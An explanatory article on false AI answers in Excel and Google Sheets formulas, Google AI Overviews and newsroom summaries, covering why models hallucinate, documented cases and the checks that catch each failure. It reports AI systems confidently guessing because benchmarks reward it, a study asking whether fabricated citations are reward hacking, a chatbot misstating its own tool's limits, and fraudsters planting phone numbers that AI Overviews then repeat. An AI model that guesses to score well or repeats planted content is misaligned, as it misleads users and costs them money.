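# False AI answers in spreadsheets, search summaries and journalism: documented failures and the checks that catch them

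## How AI text reaches a cell, a search page or an article, and why it can be false

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. Companies have built these models into tools that people use to find facts and figures. A spreadsheet formula can send a question to a model and show the reply as a value in a cell. Google puts an AI-written answer, called an AI Overview, above its search results. Journalists paste reports and transcripts into chatbots and get back notes, summaries and draft paragraphs. In all of these places the output looks finished, but some of it is false.

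This is commonly called hallucination, which strictly means text that a model presents as fact and that neither its sources nor the world supports. Confabulation usually means the same thing, though some researchers use it only for arbitrary wrong answers that change from run to run. Hallucination is often defined more loosely. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) includes any confident answer that isn't true, even a falsehood that a model copies accurately from a web page, which the strict definition excludes. Any count of hallucinations therefore depends on the definition used. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of 21 sources, gives no pooled rate, partly because those sources defined the word differently.

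### How a model produces text

Models work on tokens, which are chunks of text that may be a whole word, part of one, or a punctuation mark. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, based on the tokens so far. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the computation again. It produces a sales total or a phone number the same way it produces "Dear Sir". Nothing in this process adds up the column or looks up the number unless the product also passes the job to a calculator or a search engine.

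The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, which includes errors and ends at a fixed cutoff date. Post-training then adjusts the model towards helpful replies that follow instructions. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science research* describes the resulting system as one that predicts plausible continuations and does not retrieve verified facts.

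Some errors come from how models split text into tokens. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. A model receives that word as something like D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters, which makes the letters harder to count. DeepSeek-R1, which generates intermediate steps before its answer, spells the word out and gets 1.

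The software usually picks the next token by a weighted random draw, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes. If "Tuesday" has a probability of 0.6, it comes up about six times in ten. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens, and at zero the software should always pick the most likely one. Each token depends on those before it, so one different draw can change the rest of the answer. A system that can give different outputs for the same input is called non-deterministic. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates, which is confabulation in the narrow sense.

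Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation but doesn't eliminate it. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that nearly every run at temperature 0.7 gave a new answer, while at zero OpenAI's GPT-4o mini still gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes the remaining variation mostly to server load. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order gives slightly different sums. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference is enough to change which one the model picks. *GYROval* (2026) reports that in the lab's demonstration, 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different completions, but only one after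 the lab switched to arithmetic routines unaffected by batch size.

An output can change and still be correct. In the programming tests of *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote between 6 and 11 versions of the code per experiment, and every version was correct. By contrast, none of the ten trials in the letter-counting example produced the right answer.

### What retrieval adds

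Retrieval means fetching web pages or documents and giving them to the model before it answers. A typical system turns the user's question into a search, selects passages from the results and places them in the prompt, which is the text the model continues. The model still generates its answer token by token, and the product attaches links. When the prompt contains a relevant passage, the most likely continuation is often a restatement of it, and Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which retrieval reduced hallucination.

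Retrieving source passages before answering does not eliminate fabrication. The passages make correct tokens more likely, but no step checks the finished sentence against them unless the tool's maker adds one. The search can also return nothing. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, quotes an earlier finding of 17 to 33% fabrication in commercial legal research tools, which search a case law database before they answer.

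An answer is grounded if the sources it links to fully support it. An ungrounded answer may still be true, because the model may have learned the fact in training. If a source is false, an answer grounded in it may be false too. Some such sources are planted content, which is false material that someone puts on the web so that search engines and models will repeat it.

### Three paths

The best-documented route into a spreadsheet cell is Excel's COPILOT function. A user could type =COPILOT("Total the sales in", B2:B13), and Excel would combine the words and the cells' contents into a single prompt, send it to an AI model and put the reply in the formula's cell. Microsoft says in its documentation that the model was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, which had a knowledge cutoff of June 2024, and that it had no access to the rest of the workbook or the internet. Excel calculates a native formula such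 as =SUM(B2:B13) itself and returns the same total every time. Microsoft told users to do numerical work with native formulas and warned that COPILOT might return different results when recalculated.

*Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025) reports results for the same model, GPT-4.1 mini, on finding faulty lines in program code. Over 13 runs at temperature zero, its answers differed between runs for 42% of the cases in one collection of programs and 71% in another. Those percentages do not carry over to spreadsheets, but they illustrate how much a model's answers can vary from run to run.

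Excel's COPILOT function never left preview. Microsoft set its end for 14 September 2026 and pointed users to a chat pane beside the sheet (*Frontier =COPILOT function in Excel will no longer be available*, 2026). Office Watch's *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()* (2026) notes that Google was still testing a similar AI() function in Sheets and that an add-in offers one for Excel, so AI text can still reach a cell through a formula. The same article explains that someone has to read a chat pane's answer, judge it and paste it in by hand, whereas a formula's answer enters the sheet without any of those steps.

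On a search page, the user types only a few words, such as "Northfield Airways refund phone number" (an invented airline). The retrieval system chooses the pages, and the model condenses them into a sentence or two. The system may fetch an outdated or fraudulent page, or the model may take a number from the right page but give it for the wrong department. The user sees one number, and the address of its source is no longer the most prominent thing on the screen.

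A journalist who pastes a report into a chatbot has chosen the source by hand, so it is presumably the right one, and the whole report becomes part of the prompt. If the journalist asks for a summary with quotations, the model generates the quotation marks and the words between them token by token, as it does all other text. Models can reproduce text from a prompt exactly and often do, but quotation marks do not force them to copy, and a likely-sounding rewording can replace the original at any token. The result is a fabricated quotation, which puts words in quotation marks that the named person did not say.

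Asking for quotations may make this worse, though the nearest evidence concerns citations. Naboulsi put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to open-weight models (models anyone can download) at different stages of training. Asking for citations increased invented ones far more in post-trained models than in models fresh from pretraining, with a gap of 41.5 or 47.8 percentage points, depending on the set of models. Asking only for a longer answer did not account for the effect. It is reasonable to guess that asking for quotations works similarly, since a model can also write something in the form of a quotation when no real one exists.

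### Four failures that need different checks

False AI outputs in spreadsheets, search summaries and articles fall into four kinds, and a check that catches one kind can miss another. The examples in the table are invented.

| Failure | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention with no source | A user asks for the phone number of a small dental practice and gets one with the right area code. No page anywhere lists it. | Looking for any source at all |
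| Misreading of a correct source | A shop's page gives members 30 days to return goods and everyone else 14. The search answer links to the page and gives 30 days for all. | Opening the link and reading the passage |
| Faithful repetition of planted content | A fraudster posts a false airline helpline on several forums. The search answer repeats the number exactly and links to a post. | Comparing the number with a source the fraudster does not control, such as the ticket |
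| Paraphrase presented as a quotation | A report reads "costs rose faster than we had planned for". The summary has the director saying "we lost control of costs". | Searching the report for the exact words |

Planted false content is hard to catch because the source does support the model's answer, so a careful reader who opens the link finds the false number confirmed. Such an answer isn't a hallucination in the strict sense. When a paraphrase appears in quotation marks, a reader may open the source, find that a director did complain about costs, and stop there. Only a search for the exact wording shows whether the quotation is real. In a spreadsheet, the usual misreading is a wrong total from correct cells, which a native formula over the same cells exposes.

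Kalai and colleagues use the standard distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, and extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or external reality. Misreading a passage in the prompt is an intrinsic hallucination, and inventing a phone number is an extrinsic one. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* sorts hallucinations by cause, separating errors that a badly worded prompt induces from those that arise inside the model. Sorting by cause helps a developer choose a remedy, but it is less useful to someone reading a finished answer, who seldom knows the cause.

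### Why models guess

A model that has no phone number to give often outputs a number anyway instead of "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, explain this in two parts.

The first part concerns pretraining, and it would hold even if the training text contained no errors. To generate only valid statements, a model must in effect be able to distinguish valid statements from invalid ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model generates false output at a rate at least roughly twice its error rate on that simpler yes-or-no task. The task is easy for spelling, which follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so if a date is absent from the training text, the model cannot distinguish the right day from the 364 wrong ones. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match the frequencies in its training text, which is what pretraining aims for.

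"Why Language Models Hallucinate" derives a lower bound on errors about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. After pretraining, a model's hallucination rate on these facts should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should be wrong on at least 20% of birthday questions. A small firm's phone number or a local councillor's remark is probably this kind of fact, unlike the capital of France.

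The theory explains how models invent false statements, but it explains less about planted content. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, an earlier version by Kalai and Santosh Vempala uses the training documents as its only standard of truth, so anything in them counts as fact. The 2025 paper assumes clean data for its proofs and treats false data separately, as another source of error.

The second part concerns what happens afterwards. Post-training is supposed to remove such errors, but developers compare and select models by their scores on benchmarks, and most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Let p be the model's confidence, meaning the probability that its best answer is right. The expected score for answering is then:

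With no penalty: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, which is never below the 0 for "I don't know".

If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, an answer with probability p of being correct has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t), which is above 0 only when p is greater than t.

At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3. (The 2025 paper gives 2 by mistake.) If a model is 60% confident, its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. Without the penalty, it should answer in both cases, and even at 1% confidence.

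*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini still scored slightly higher on accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly.

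Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust to it. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four leading models they tested still scored below zero, worse than if they had abstained every time. Newer models respond better, though unevenly. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports scores at a penalty of 9 for eight models on two sets of problems, some solvable and some flawed. Stating the rule raised the score in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and problem set, and 6 still ended below zero. Claude Opus 5's score rose from −63 to a perfect 18 on one set, but only from −151 to −97 on the other.

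No single confidence threshold suits every use. Kalai and colleagues observe that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. A made-up phone number for a bank is surely closer to the more harmful error. With the threshold t set at 0.99, the penalty for a wrong number would be 99 points.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject this explanation entirely. They argue that hallucination comes from the transformer, the design behind most current language models. On their account, a transformer must always continue the text, but it represents associations between words rather than the world, so it cannot detect internally when it lacks the facts. They argue that better incentives change only its surface behavior. Their evidence is an external checker, the Licensing Oracle, which tests each claim against a structured store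 of facts and makes the model abstain when the claim fails. They report that no false answers got through this checker.

Part of this objection seems too strong, because "I don't know" is itself a continuation, and GPT-5-mini produced it often enough to cut its errors sharply. Ackermann and Emanuilov allow that incentives may reduce hallucination but deny that incentives can end it. On that point they are closer to Kalai and colleagues than they sound. Kalai and colleagues' own example of a system that never hallucinates answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums on a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know". Its reliability, like the Oracle's, comes from outside the language model.

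The claim that rewards cause the guessing is also less settled than the arithmetic. Naboulsi found that post-training raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8% to 56.7%, which fits the incentive account. But he had predicted that the rise would be steepest where the incentive to invent was strongest, and it was not. Instruction-following alone could explain the same results. His verdict is "possibly, but not proven", and he thinks proof would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

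### What each kind of evidence can show

A case report describes one incident. It establishes that a failure happened and often how it got past the people involved, but it gives no rate, and case reports include only errors that someone noticed. In a controlled test, researchers set tasks with known answers, so they can compare models or change one condition at a time, as Naboulsi did with the prompt, but the tasks may be poorly chosen. *Journalists need their own benchmark tests for AI tools* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) argues that AI companies' tests miss what newsrooms need. In an audit, researchers put a planned set of queries to a live product, such as AI Overviews, and grade the answers to estimate how often it is wrong. The estimate applies only to those queries at that time, and graders make mistakes too. Naboulsi used a language model with web search to grade citations, and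 during the study it began failing to find works that exist, so the fabrication rates from that period are upper bounds. Surveys can reach errors that never became public, and they are the usual source on whether people check AI answers at all, but respondents may misremember their habits and cannot report a false answer that they still believe.

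## Case reports: wrong figures from Excel's COPILOT function

Microsoft released the COPILOT function to preview testers in August 2025. Pidgeon (2025), a director on the Excel team, announced it in *You can now bring AI to your formulas with COPILOT function* and suggested using it to brainstorm, summarise text, sort comments into categories and draw up lists. Within a week, the accountants' body ICAEW published a test in which the function got a simple sales projection wrong. Most of the public evidence about its errors comes from that article and a few similar ones, whose writers tried the function on small examples.

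### What went in and what came out

The full syntax was =COPILOT(prompt_part1, [context1], [prompt_part2], [context2], ...). Each prompt part was text in quotation marks, and each context was a cell or range. Excel joined them in order. In Microsoft's example, =COPILOT("Classify", B1:B10, "into one of the following categories", A1:A4), the model received one instruction with ten values in the middle and four categories at the end. It received nothing else from the sheet, not even a heading in the row above the range. In *Introducing Excel's New COPILOT Function*, Bastick (2025) left the headings out of one range, and the resulting summary labelled its totals "Sum of Values", although the column's heading in the sheet was Sales.

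One call could fill a whole block of cells, but Microsoft allowed only 100 calls every ten minutes and 300 an hour. A call on a large range counted once, while the same formula copied down a column counted once per row, so Pidgeon advised users who needed more calls to pass larger ranges. But she also listed as a known fault that the function could leave out rows when it returned a large table. To avoid this, she advised users to ask for smaller tables, which was hard to do while passing larger ranges.

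The function also didn't show how it reached its answers. Clicking on a COPILOT cell showed only the prompt, whereas clicking on a native formula shows which cells it uses and what it does with them. To check a COPILOT number, users had to calculate it again by other means.

### A sales projection that was 20 out

Bastick asked the function for the sales of five products over five years from 2025, and gave it all the data it needed in three ranges: the product names, the first-year sales and the annual growth rates. The function returned a complete table, laid out as he had asked. One cell showed 22,517 instead of 22,497. Every figure for the final year was wrong, some slightly and others more noticeably.

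The error in that one cell is 20 ÷ 22,497, or about 0.09%. Both numbers round to 22,500, so someone checking the table against an earlier rough estimate would accept either. If a chart showed the correct value as a bar 10 centimetres tall, the error would add less than a tenth of a millimetre. Bastick thought the worst part was that the numbers almost looked right.

The correct calculation is ordinary compound growth:

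sales in a given year = first-year sales × (1 + growth rate)^(years since the first year)

Suppose a product sells 20,000 units in 2025 and grows by 4% a year. These inputs are invented, and chosen because they happen to give 22,497 in 2028. With the first-year sales in B2, the growth rate in C2 and the years 2025 to 2029 in D1 to H1, the user types this into D2 and copies it across to H2:

=$B2*(1+$C2)^(D$1-$D$1)

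The dollar signs stop Excel from shifting those references as you copy the formula along the row. For 2028, Excel calculates 20,000 × 1.04³ = 22,497.28. The whole row, rounded, is 20,000, 20,800, 21,632, 22,497 and 23,397. If 22,517 replaced the fourth number, the row would still look normal, but a second row showing yearly growth would reveal the error, because growth would be 4.1% in 2028 and 3.9% in 2029 instead of 4%. The formula is also much shorter than Bastick's prompt.

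The final year may have been the least accurate because it needs the most multiplications and the model was generating digits rather than calculating, but nobody has tested that explanation on this table. The function did appear to get quarterly totals right when Bastick asked it to calculate them from a year of sales. His projection is a single output from a non-deterministic function, so it can't show how often such errors occur. He was looking for mistakes, and he found this one before anybody used the figures.

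### A sum of numbers the model never received

A more widely mocked failure began with a social media post about the formula =COPILOT("sum the numbers above"). Office Watch's *Excel's Copilot() Function Can Be Dangerous in the Wrong Hands* confirmed the failure. The formula returned 15, and the testers could not work out why. Changing the prompt to "sum all the numbers above" gave a different answer that they couldn't explain either. Asking for the sum of "the numbers in cells C1:C3" also failed.

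The likely explanation is that none of these formulas passed a range. The model received a few words and no numbers, and "above" means nothing without a sheet to look at. Even the version that mentions C1:C3 has the address inside the quotation marks, so Excel would have sent the characters "C1:C3" and not the contents of the cells. The 15 was therefore probably an invention with no source, whereas 22,517 was a wrong result from correct data. (It is also the sum of the numbers from 1 to 5, a likely column in a made-up example, but that is a guess.)

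Office Watch called this a "deeply stupid use" of the function, but also asked Microsoft for better warnings. Blaming the user seems a bit harsh, since Excel rejects =SUM() with nothing in the brackets, while COPILOT returned a number when asked to add up nothing. In her announcement, Pidgeon had already written that Microsoft was looking into guidance for unsuitable prompts, and her example was =COPILOT("Sum these values",A1:A10). A year later, Office Watch was still describing one general notice that AI-generated content may be incorrect, which can't help users decide which cells to check because it is attached to every answer, right or wrong.

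### Lists with missing rows

The function also got facts wrong. Bastick asked for the countries of the European Union and got the correct 27. When he changed the region, apparently to the United States, the list had the wrong number of states. The function's list of Australian states included the Australian Capital Territory and the Northern Territory, which are not states.

Office Watch's *Excel's COPILOT() Function Gets Facts Wrong* describes a longer series of tests. The testers started from Microsoft's example, a list of airports, and asked for those in Australian cities of more than half a million people. The function omitted Gold Coast, Canberra and Newcastle. Gold Coast appeared in another list on the same sheet after small changes to the prompt that were unrelated to the city. A British list omitted Gatwick and London City. When the testers also asked for each airport's distance from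 a particular place, Gatwick appeared, but London City, which was closer to that place, did not.

COPILOT's table of US presidents was fine until Office Watch asked for it in order of age at inauguration. George Washington and other early presidents were then missing, and the rest were listed by inauguration date. This could be the omitted-rows fault that Pidgeon had listed, though Office Watch doesn't make that connection.

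The COPILOT function's list of United Nations members had 194 entries, but the UN has 193 members. Office Watch found two non-members on the list: Vatican City, with a note that it is an observer, and Palestine, shown as a full member since 29 November 2012, when the General Assembly actually made it an observer state. That leaves 192 entries, so at least one real member was missing. If one more had been missing, the list would have had exactly 193 entries, and a count would not have caught the errors.

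A missing row is harder to spot than a wrong number because nothing in the sheet shows that it is missing. If someone then counts or totals the list, the result will be wrong.

### What Microsoft told users to avoid

Microsoft never presented the function as a calculator. At launch, its support page listed five uses to avoid.

| Use to avoid | Microsoft's alternative or reason |
|---|---|
| Numerical calculations | Use native formulas such as SUM, AVERAGE and IF |
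| Questions that need other context | The function had access only to the prompt and the ranges passed to it |
| Looking up data in the workbook | Use XLOOKUP |
| Work with legal, regulatory or compliance implications, including financial reporting | Avoid AI-generated outputs where the stakes are high |
| Recent or real-time data | The model's knowledge ended before June 2024, and results could change on recalculation |

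By June 2026 Microsoft had added web search and removed the last item. The updated support page, Microsoft's *COPILOT Function*, still listed the other four, and the model was still GPT-4.1 mini. References to the web sources were "coming soon", so a figure from the web could appear in a cell with no link to check.

Critics thought the exclusions left very few uses for the function. PC Gamer's *Microsoft launches Copilot AI function in Excel* said they covered most of what people use Excel for. Microsoft recommended native formulas for any task requiring accuracy or reproducibility, which Bastick said meant any task. Windows Central's *Microsoft is ditching the COPILOT function in Excel before it even launches* called the limits "quite restrictive" given how many people use Excel for important work.

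In the function's defence, it was meant for text. Microsoft recommended it for summarising and classifying text, and for generating sample data or simple descriptions. No ordinary formula can read a comment about a coffee machine and decide whether it is a complaint. Office Watch criticised the function but considered this a new ability and was annoyed to lose it. Some evidence suggests that the function did this well. In Chris Menard Training's *Excel COPILOT Function Is Going Away*, the function rated 40 comments about a cafeteria in about 30 seconds, and the few ratings that Menard checked were right. It also extracted the postal codes from 26 untidy addresses.

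In practice, it is hard to keep the function's text output separate from numerical work, because people count classifications. Menard asked for "positive or negative", but the function labelled at least one comment "Mixed", so counts of the two requested ratings would total less than 40. Pidgeon had also promoted using the function inside formulas such as IF and SWITCH, where its answers would feed directly into other results.

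The function was also easy to misunderstand. PC Gamer reported that it generated formulas, when it actually returned values. Bastick asked Microsoft's Copilot chatbot how the function worked, and the chatbot recommended it for formulas, denied that it had usage limits and got the syntax wrong. Anyone who believed either account would have had good reason to expect correct sums.

### Withdrawal

Microsoft had been planning a full release of the COPILOT function. The release date was still December 2026 when the company updated its product roadmap entry, Microsoft's *Excel* (2025), in February 2026. But on 13 August, Microsoft announced that it would retire the function on 14 September. The only purpose it gave was to "streamline the Copilot experience within Excel", and it did not mention accuracy.

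TechRadar's *Microsoft is dropping its Excel Copilot function after only a year* attributed the decision to redundancy, since other parts of Excel gave access to the same AI. Menard, who says he loved the function, came to agree after trying the same kinds of task in the Copilot pane. The pane was at least as fast, and for the postal codes it wrote a native formula that he could inspect.

Other explanations are guesses. Office Watch, which made clear that it was guessing, suggested the cost of running the model, fear of lawsuits or bad publicity over wrong data, and security. Windows Central thought Microsoft might be reining in Copilot more generally. There is no public evidence that Microsoft dropped the function because it got sums wrong. The replacement also comes with a similar warning. In *Frequently asked questions about Copilot in Excel*, Microsoft tells users that the content can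 be inaccurate and that they need to verify it.

At first it was unclear what would happen to formulas in existing workbooks. Microsoft now says that results Excel had already calculated stay in the workbook as stored values. When such a cell recalculates, it shows #NAME?, the error for an unrecognised name. Office Watch warned that if a formula's answer had filled several cells, the whole block can go blank when the formula stops working.

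Values that users pasted in beforehand may cause more trouble than error messages, which are at least visible. Microsoft had suggested copying results and pasting them as values to stop them changing, and Office Watch told everyone to do this before the deadline. Pasting as values keeps the number but discards the formula, including the prompt, so a pasted 22,517 looks exactly like a number that a colleague typed in.

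### The AI function in Google Sheets

Google's equivalent is still available. Office Watch described it in August 2026 as still in testing, but Google (2025) had listed it for several paid Workspace and AI plans the previous October. A user types =AI("prompt", range), or =Gemini() in the same form, selects the cell and clicks "Generate and Insert". The answer changes only when the user clicks to refresh it. Google does not support putting the function inside another formula such as IF, which removes one of the ways a wrong COPILOT answer could enter a calculation unnoticed.

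Since October 2025, Google's spreadsheet function has drawn on Google Search results, and Google encourages people to look up figures with it by giving an example that asks for the population of a capital city. Google's help page includes a warning that Gemini features may suggest inaccurate information and that nobody should rely on them for medical, legal, financial or other professional advice. Google doesn't tell users there, as Microsoft does, to do calculations with native formulas. When a user inserts an answer, the sheet's version history attributes the edit to that user, so a reviewer who checks the history will see a colleague's name beside a number that the colleague may never have checked.

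In April 2026, Google launched Fill with Gemini, which fills a selected block of cells with generated content without the user writing a formula (Google, 2026). It became available in 11 more languages in July (Google, *Fill with Gemini in Sheets now available in 11 additional languages*, 2026). At the end of October, Google added web sources for individual cells and raised the limit to 3,000 cells per request, according to Sood's *Gemini in Google Sheets is getting faster, smarter, and easier to trust* (2026). Sood points out that a source makes checking easier but doesn't guarantee accuracy. At ten seconds a cell, opening the sources for 3,000 cells would still take more than eight hours.

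### Wrong figures that reached a decision

As of early December 2026, there is no well-sourced public case of a wrong figure from COPILOT or Google's AI function ending up in published accounts, a budget or a decision. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because an organisation that finds such an error has little reason to announce it, and a pasted value doesn't show where it came from. The documented cases involve AI-generated figures that did not come through these spreadsheet functions.

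The best-sourced case comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). In June 2025 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported on a tool that Sahil Lavingia, an engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency, had built to find contracts the VA could cancel. His script sent the beginning of each contract to an older OpenAI model and requested details, including the total value. The model returned a value of $34 million for each of about 1,100 contracts. Some were worth as little as $35,000, so the model had overstated their value nearly a thousandfold.

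The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each document. ProPublica analyzed the prompts and found that the model sometimes took an irrelevant number from the page or used an outdated version of the contract. The correct values were already in public databases such as USASpending, so a model wasn't needed to find them.

Unlike the extra 20 in Bastick's projection, these errors were easy to see. Anyone who sorted the column would have found the same value about 1,100 times, adding up to some $37 billion. The wrong figures got into a process for cancelling contracts, but nobody has shown that they changed an outcome. The tool marked more than 2,000 contracts as candidates for cancellation, and ProPublica identified at least two dozen of those that the VA had cancelled. But the model marked contracts in a separate step, and the reasons it gave were mostly about whether a contract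 supported "direct patient care". Lavingia says that VA staff later corrected the values and that no contract ended without human review, though VA employees told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions.

In February 2026 Randy Trani, a school superintendent in Alaska, told his board that the Galena district was spending $31 million on a new building, and used this to criticise the state's school funding rules. According to Alaska Public Media's *Mat-Su superintendent cites incorrect data in homeschool funding presentation after AI use* (2026), the figure came from an AI-generated summary of a meeting in Galena, Illinois, which a website had labelled as Galena, Alaska. Trani's slides disclosed that the information came from AI. Galena's own superintendent spotted the mistake within a week, and Trani published a correction. Checking the arithmetic would not have caught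 the error, since the figure may well have been right for Illinois.

AB magazine, an accountancy publication, mentions a US$200 billion error that EY Canada made in a published report rather than a spreadsheet, and argues that an analytical review would have exposed it. An analytical review compares a figure with the value expected from related figures, and works far better on an error of that size than on one of 0.09%.

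Evidence beyond these cases is thin. Quinn's *AI Tax Advice Could Sink Businesses, Accountants Warn* reports that the accounting software company Dext polled 500 UK accountants and bookkeepers, and half knew of businesses that had lost money through wrong AI advice. The question was about financial and tax advice from chatbots, not spreadsheet figures, and several respondents could have had the same business in mind. A consultant's story, repeated by AlgeriaTech, is closer to what Bastick feared. In it, a team used Anthropic's Claude to prepare quarterly board presentations, and for months nobody noticed that some of the numbers were invented, because they were close to the real ones. The story doesn't name the company, so outsiders can't check it.

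## Case reports: search answers that gave out fraudsters' phone numbers

Someone who calls a fraudster's phone number from a search answer can lose money the same day, whereas a wrong figure in a spreadsheet can go unnoticed for years. Victims have a card statement and a good reason to complain, so more of these cases become public. But the accounts are often vague about which part of the search page the number came from.

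### A shuttle to a cruise ship

In the summer of 2025 Alex Rivlin, who runs a real estate company in Las Vegas, was about to leave for a cruise in Europe and needed a shuttle to the ship. He couldn't find a customer service number in Royal Caribbean's app, so he searched Google. Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray* gives his full query as "royal caribbean customer service phone number 24 hours usa". In the Washington Post's *Google’s AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025), Rivlin said that an AI Overview highlighted a number, and he called it.

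The person who answered knew what Royal Caribbean's shuttles in Venice cost and where they picked people up. When Rivlin questioned some fees and gratuities, the agent explained them persuasively and offered to waive the shuttle fee. Rivlin agreed to pay $768 and gave his card details. He noticed that the charge came from a company he had never heard of. Two more charges, both bogus, appeared the next day. He cancelled the card and got the charges reversed.

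Only Rivlin saw what was on his screen, but the Post found good support for his account. Its columnist and Mike Blumenthal, an analyst at the research company Near Media, found that Google and ChatGPT listed the same number for the helplines of other cruise lines, including Disney and Princess. A single wrong number could be an honest mix-up, but it is hard to explain except as fraud when the same number is listed for several competing cruise lines and the person who answers plays along.

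### Which part of the page gave the number

Swiggy, an Indian food delivery company, handles complaints by chat in its app and has no customer helpline, so any helpline number under its name is false. In April 2024 the food influencer Nikhil Chawla said that fraudsters had robbed his 65-year-old father, whose breakfast order had not arrived. According to NDTV's *Influencer Claims Elderly Father Lost Rs 3 Lakhs* (2024), the father googled "Swiggy call centre" and called the first number that came up. The man who answered took Rs 35,000 from him through UPI, India's instant payment system. When the father called again to ask for a refund, a second man blamed a colleague, and the fraudsters then took control of his phone and charged another Rs 250,000 to 300,000 to his credit card. He lost roughly $3,400 to $4,000 in total. NDTV said it did not vouch for Chawla's account.

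That number seems to have come from an ordinary search result. Chawla didn't mention an AI answer, and Google didn't release AI Overviews to the general public until the following month, starting in the United States. Yet Tech Edition's *Google’s AI results show fake support numbers, raising scam concerns* (2025) presents the same loss as an example of what Google's AI tools are doing.

A second Swiggy case, from 2025, has a similar problem. Android Central blames AI Overviews, but it reports that a Reddit user's friend searched for "Swiggy customer care number" and "received a phone number", which could have come from anywhere on the page. The supposed agent asked the friend to share their screen and accept a payment request. The friend seems to have ended the call before losing any money.

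Google's AI did give out doubtful Swiggy numbers on another occasion. Tech Edition reports that AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, correctly described Swiggy as offering support mainly through its app, but then listed three phone numbers. One was a line for Swiggy's business partners. The other two didn't appear in any official directory. A misled customer had complained about one of them on a consumer website, but Tech Edition doesn't say where that customer found the number.

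The link to AI is firmer for two airlines because the people who reported the numbers said where they saw them. Android Authority's *Think twice about using numbers supplied by Google's AI Overviews* (2025) describes a Reddit user who asked Google how to fix a misspelled name on a Southwest ticket and got a scam number in the AI Overview. The user warned that the scammers try to charge hundreds of dollars for the correction. Another user found a scam number for British Airways in an AI Overview, reported it and saw it corrected within three months. Neither report mentions a loss.

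The source of the number is also unclear in the 2026 case with the largest sum, which Couch-Friedman (2026) describes in *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results*. Couch-Friedman, ombudsman columnist at the travel website The Points Guy, says she regularly helps people who have lost thousands of dollars after calling a false number from Google. In this case, Marcia Hannon was arranging a trip from Boston to Geneva for six travellers in their seventies and eighties. Swiss International Air Lines had changed a flight, leaving them too little time to change planes in Zurich. The number on their tickets no longer worked. The airline's website chat put Hannon behind 47 other people, and after more than an hour she was still behind 47 people.

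Hannon then searched Google and called the number it displayed. Someone answered immediately, promised to change the tickets and emailed her a card authorisation form with the Swiss logo. She signed it, and American Express notified her of a $4,500 charge from a digital marketplace unconnected to the airline. The card company had already flagged the charge as suspicious, and it did not go through. Couch-Friedman says that both AI Overviews and AI Mode present scam numbers as official ones, but she says only that Google "displayed" the number Hannon called, so it may have been an ordinary search result rather than an AI answer.

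Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports on the scale of the fraud but names no victims. Three Israeli security researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, built a system that detected active campaigns against 374 brands, including Lufthansa, Delta, Airbnb and Chase. The fraudsters' phone numbers appeared in search engines and in chatbots' answers. Many of the call centres apparently offer to help, at prices far above the official ones. If so, some callers may get their flight changed and never learn that they dealt with an impostor, and complaints would understate the problem. The number of brands targeted doesn't show how many people lost money.

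Of these cases, only Rivlin's combines an identified AI answer with a named person who paid. This is partly because reports depend on what victims remember, and someone who has just lost money remembers the call but probably not whether the number was in the coloured box at the top or just below it.

### How a planted number gets into an answer

According to the Post, fraudsters write on review sites, message boards and other websites that a number they control belongs to a well-known company. Google's systems look for signs that information is relevant and credible, and one such sign is that many pages agree, so the fraud works without anyone breaking into Google or altering a model. Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026), which summarises an investigation by WIRED, reports that the numbers appear mostly on obscure sites. Couch-Friedman also describes fraudsters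 who hack the websites of universities, charities, museums and government bodies and add pages that the sites' administrators don't notice.

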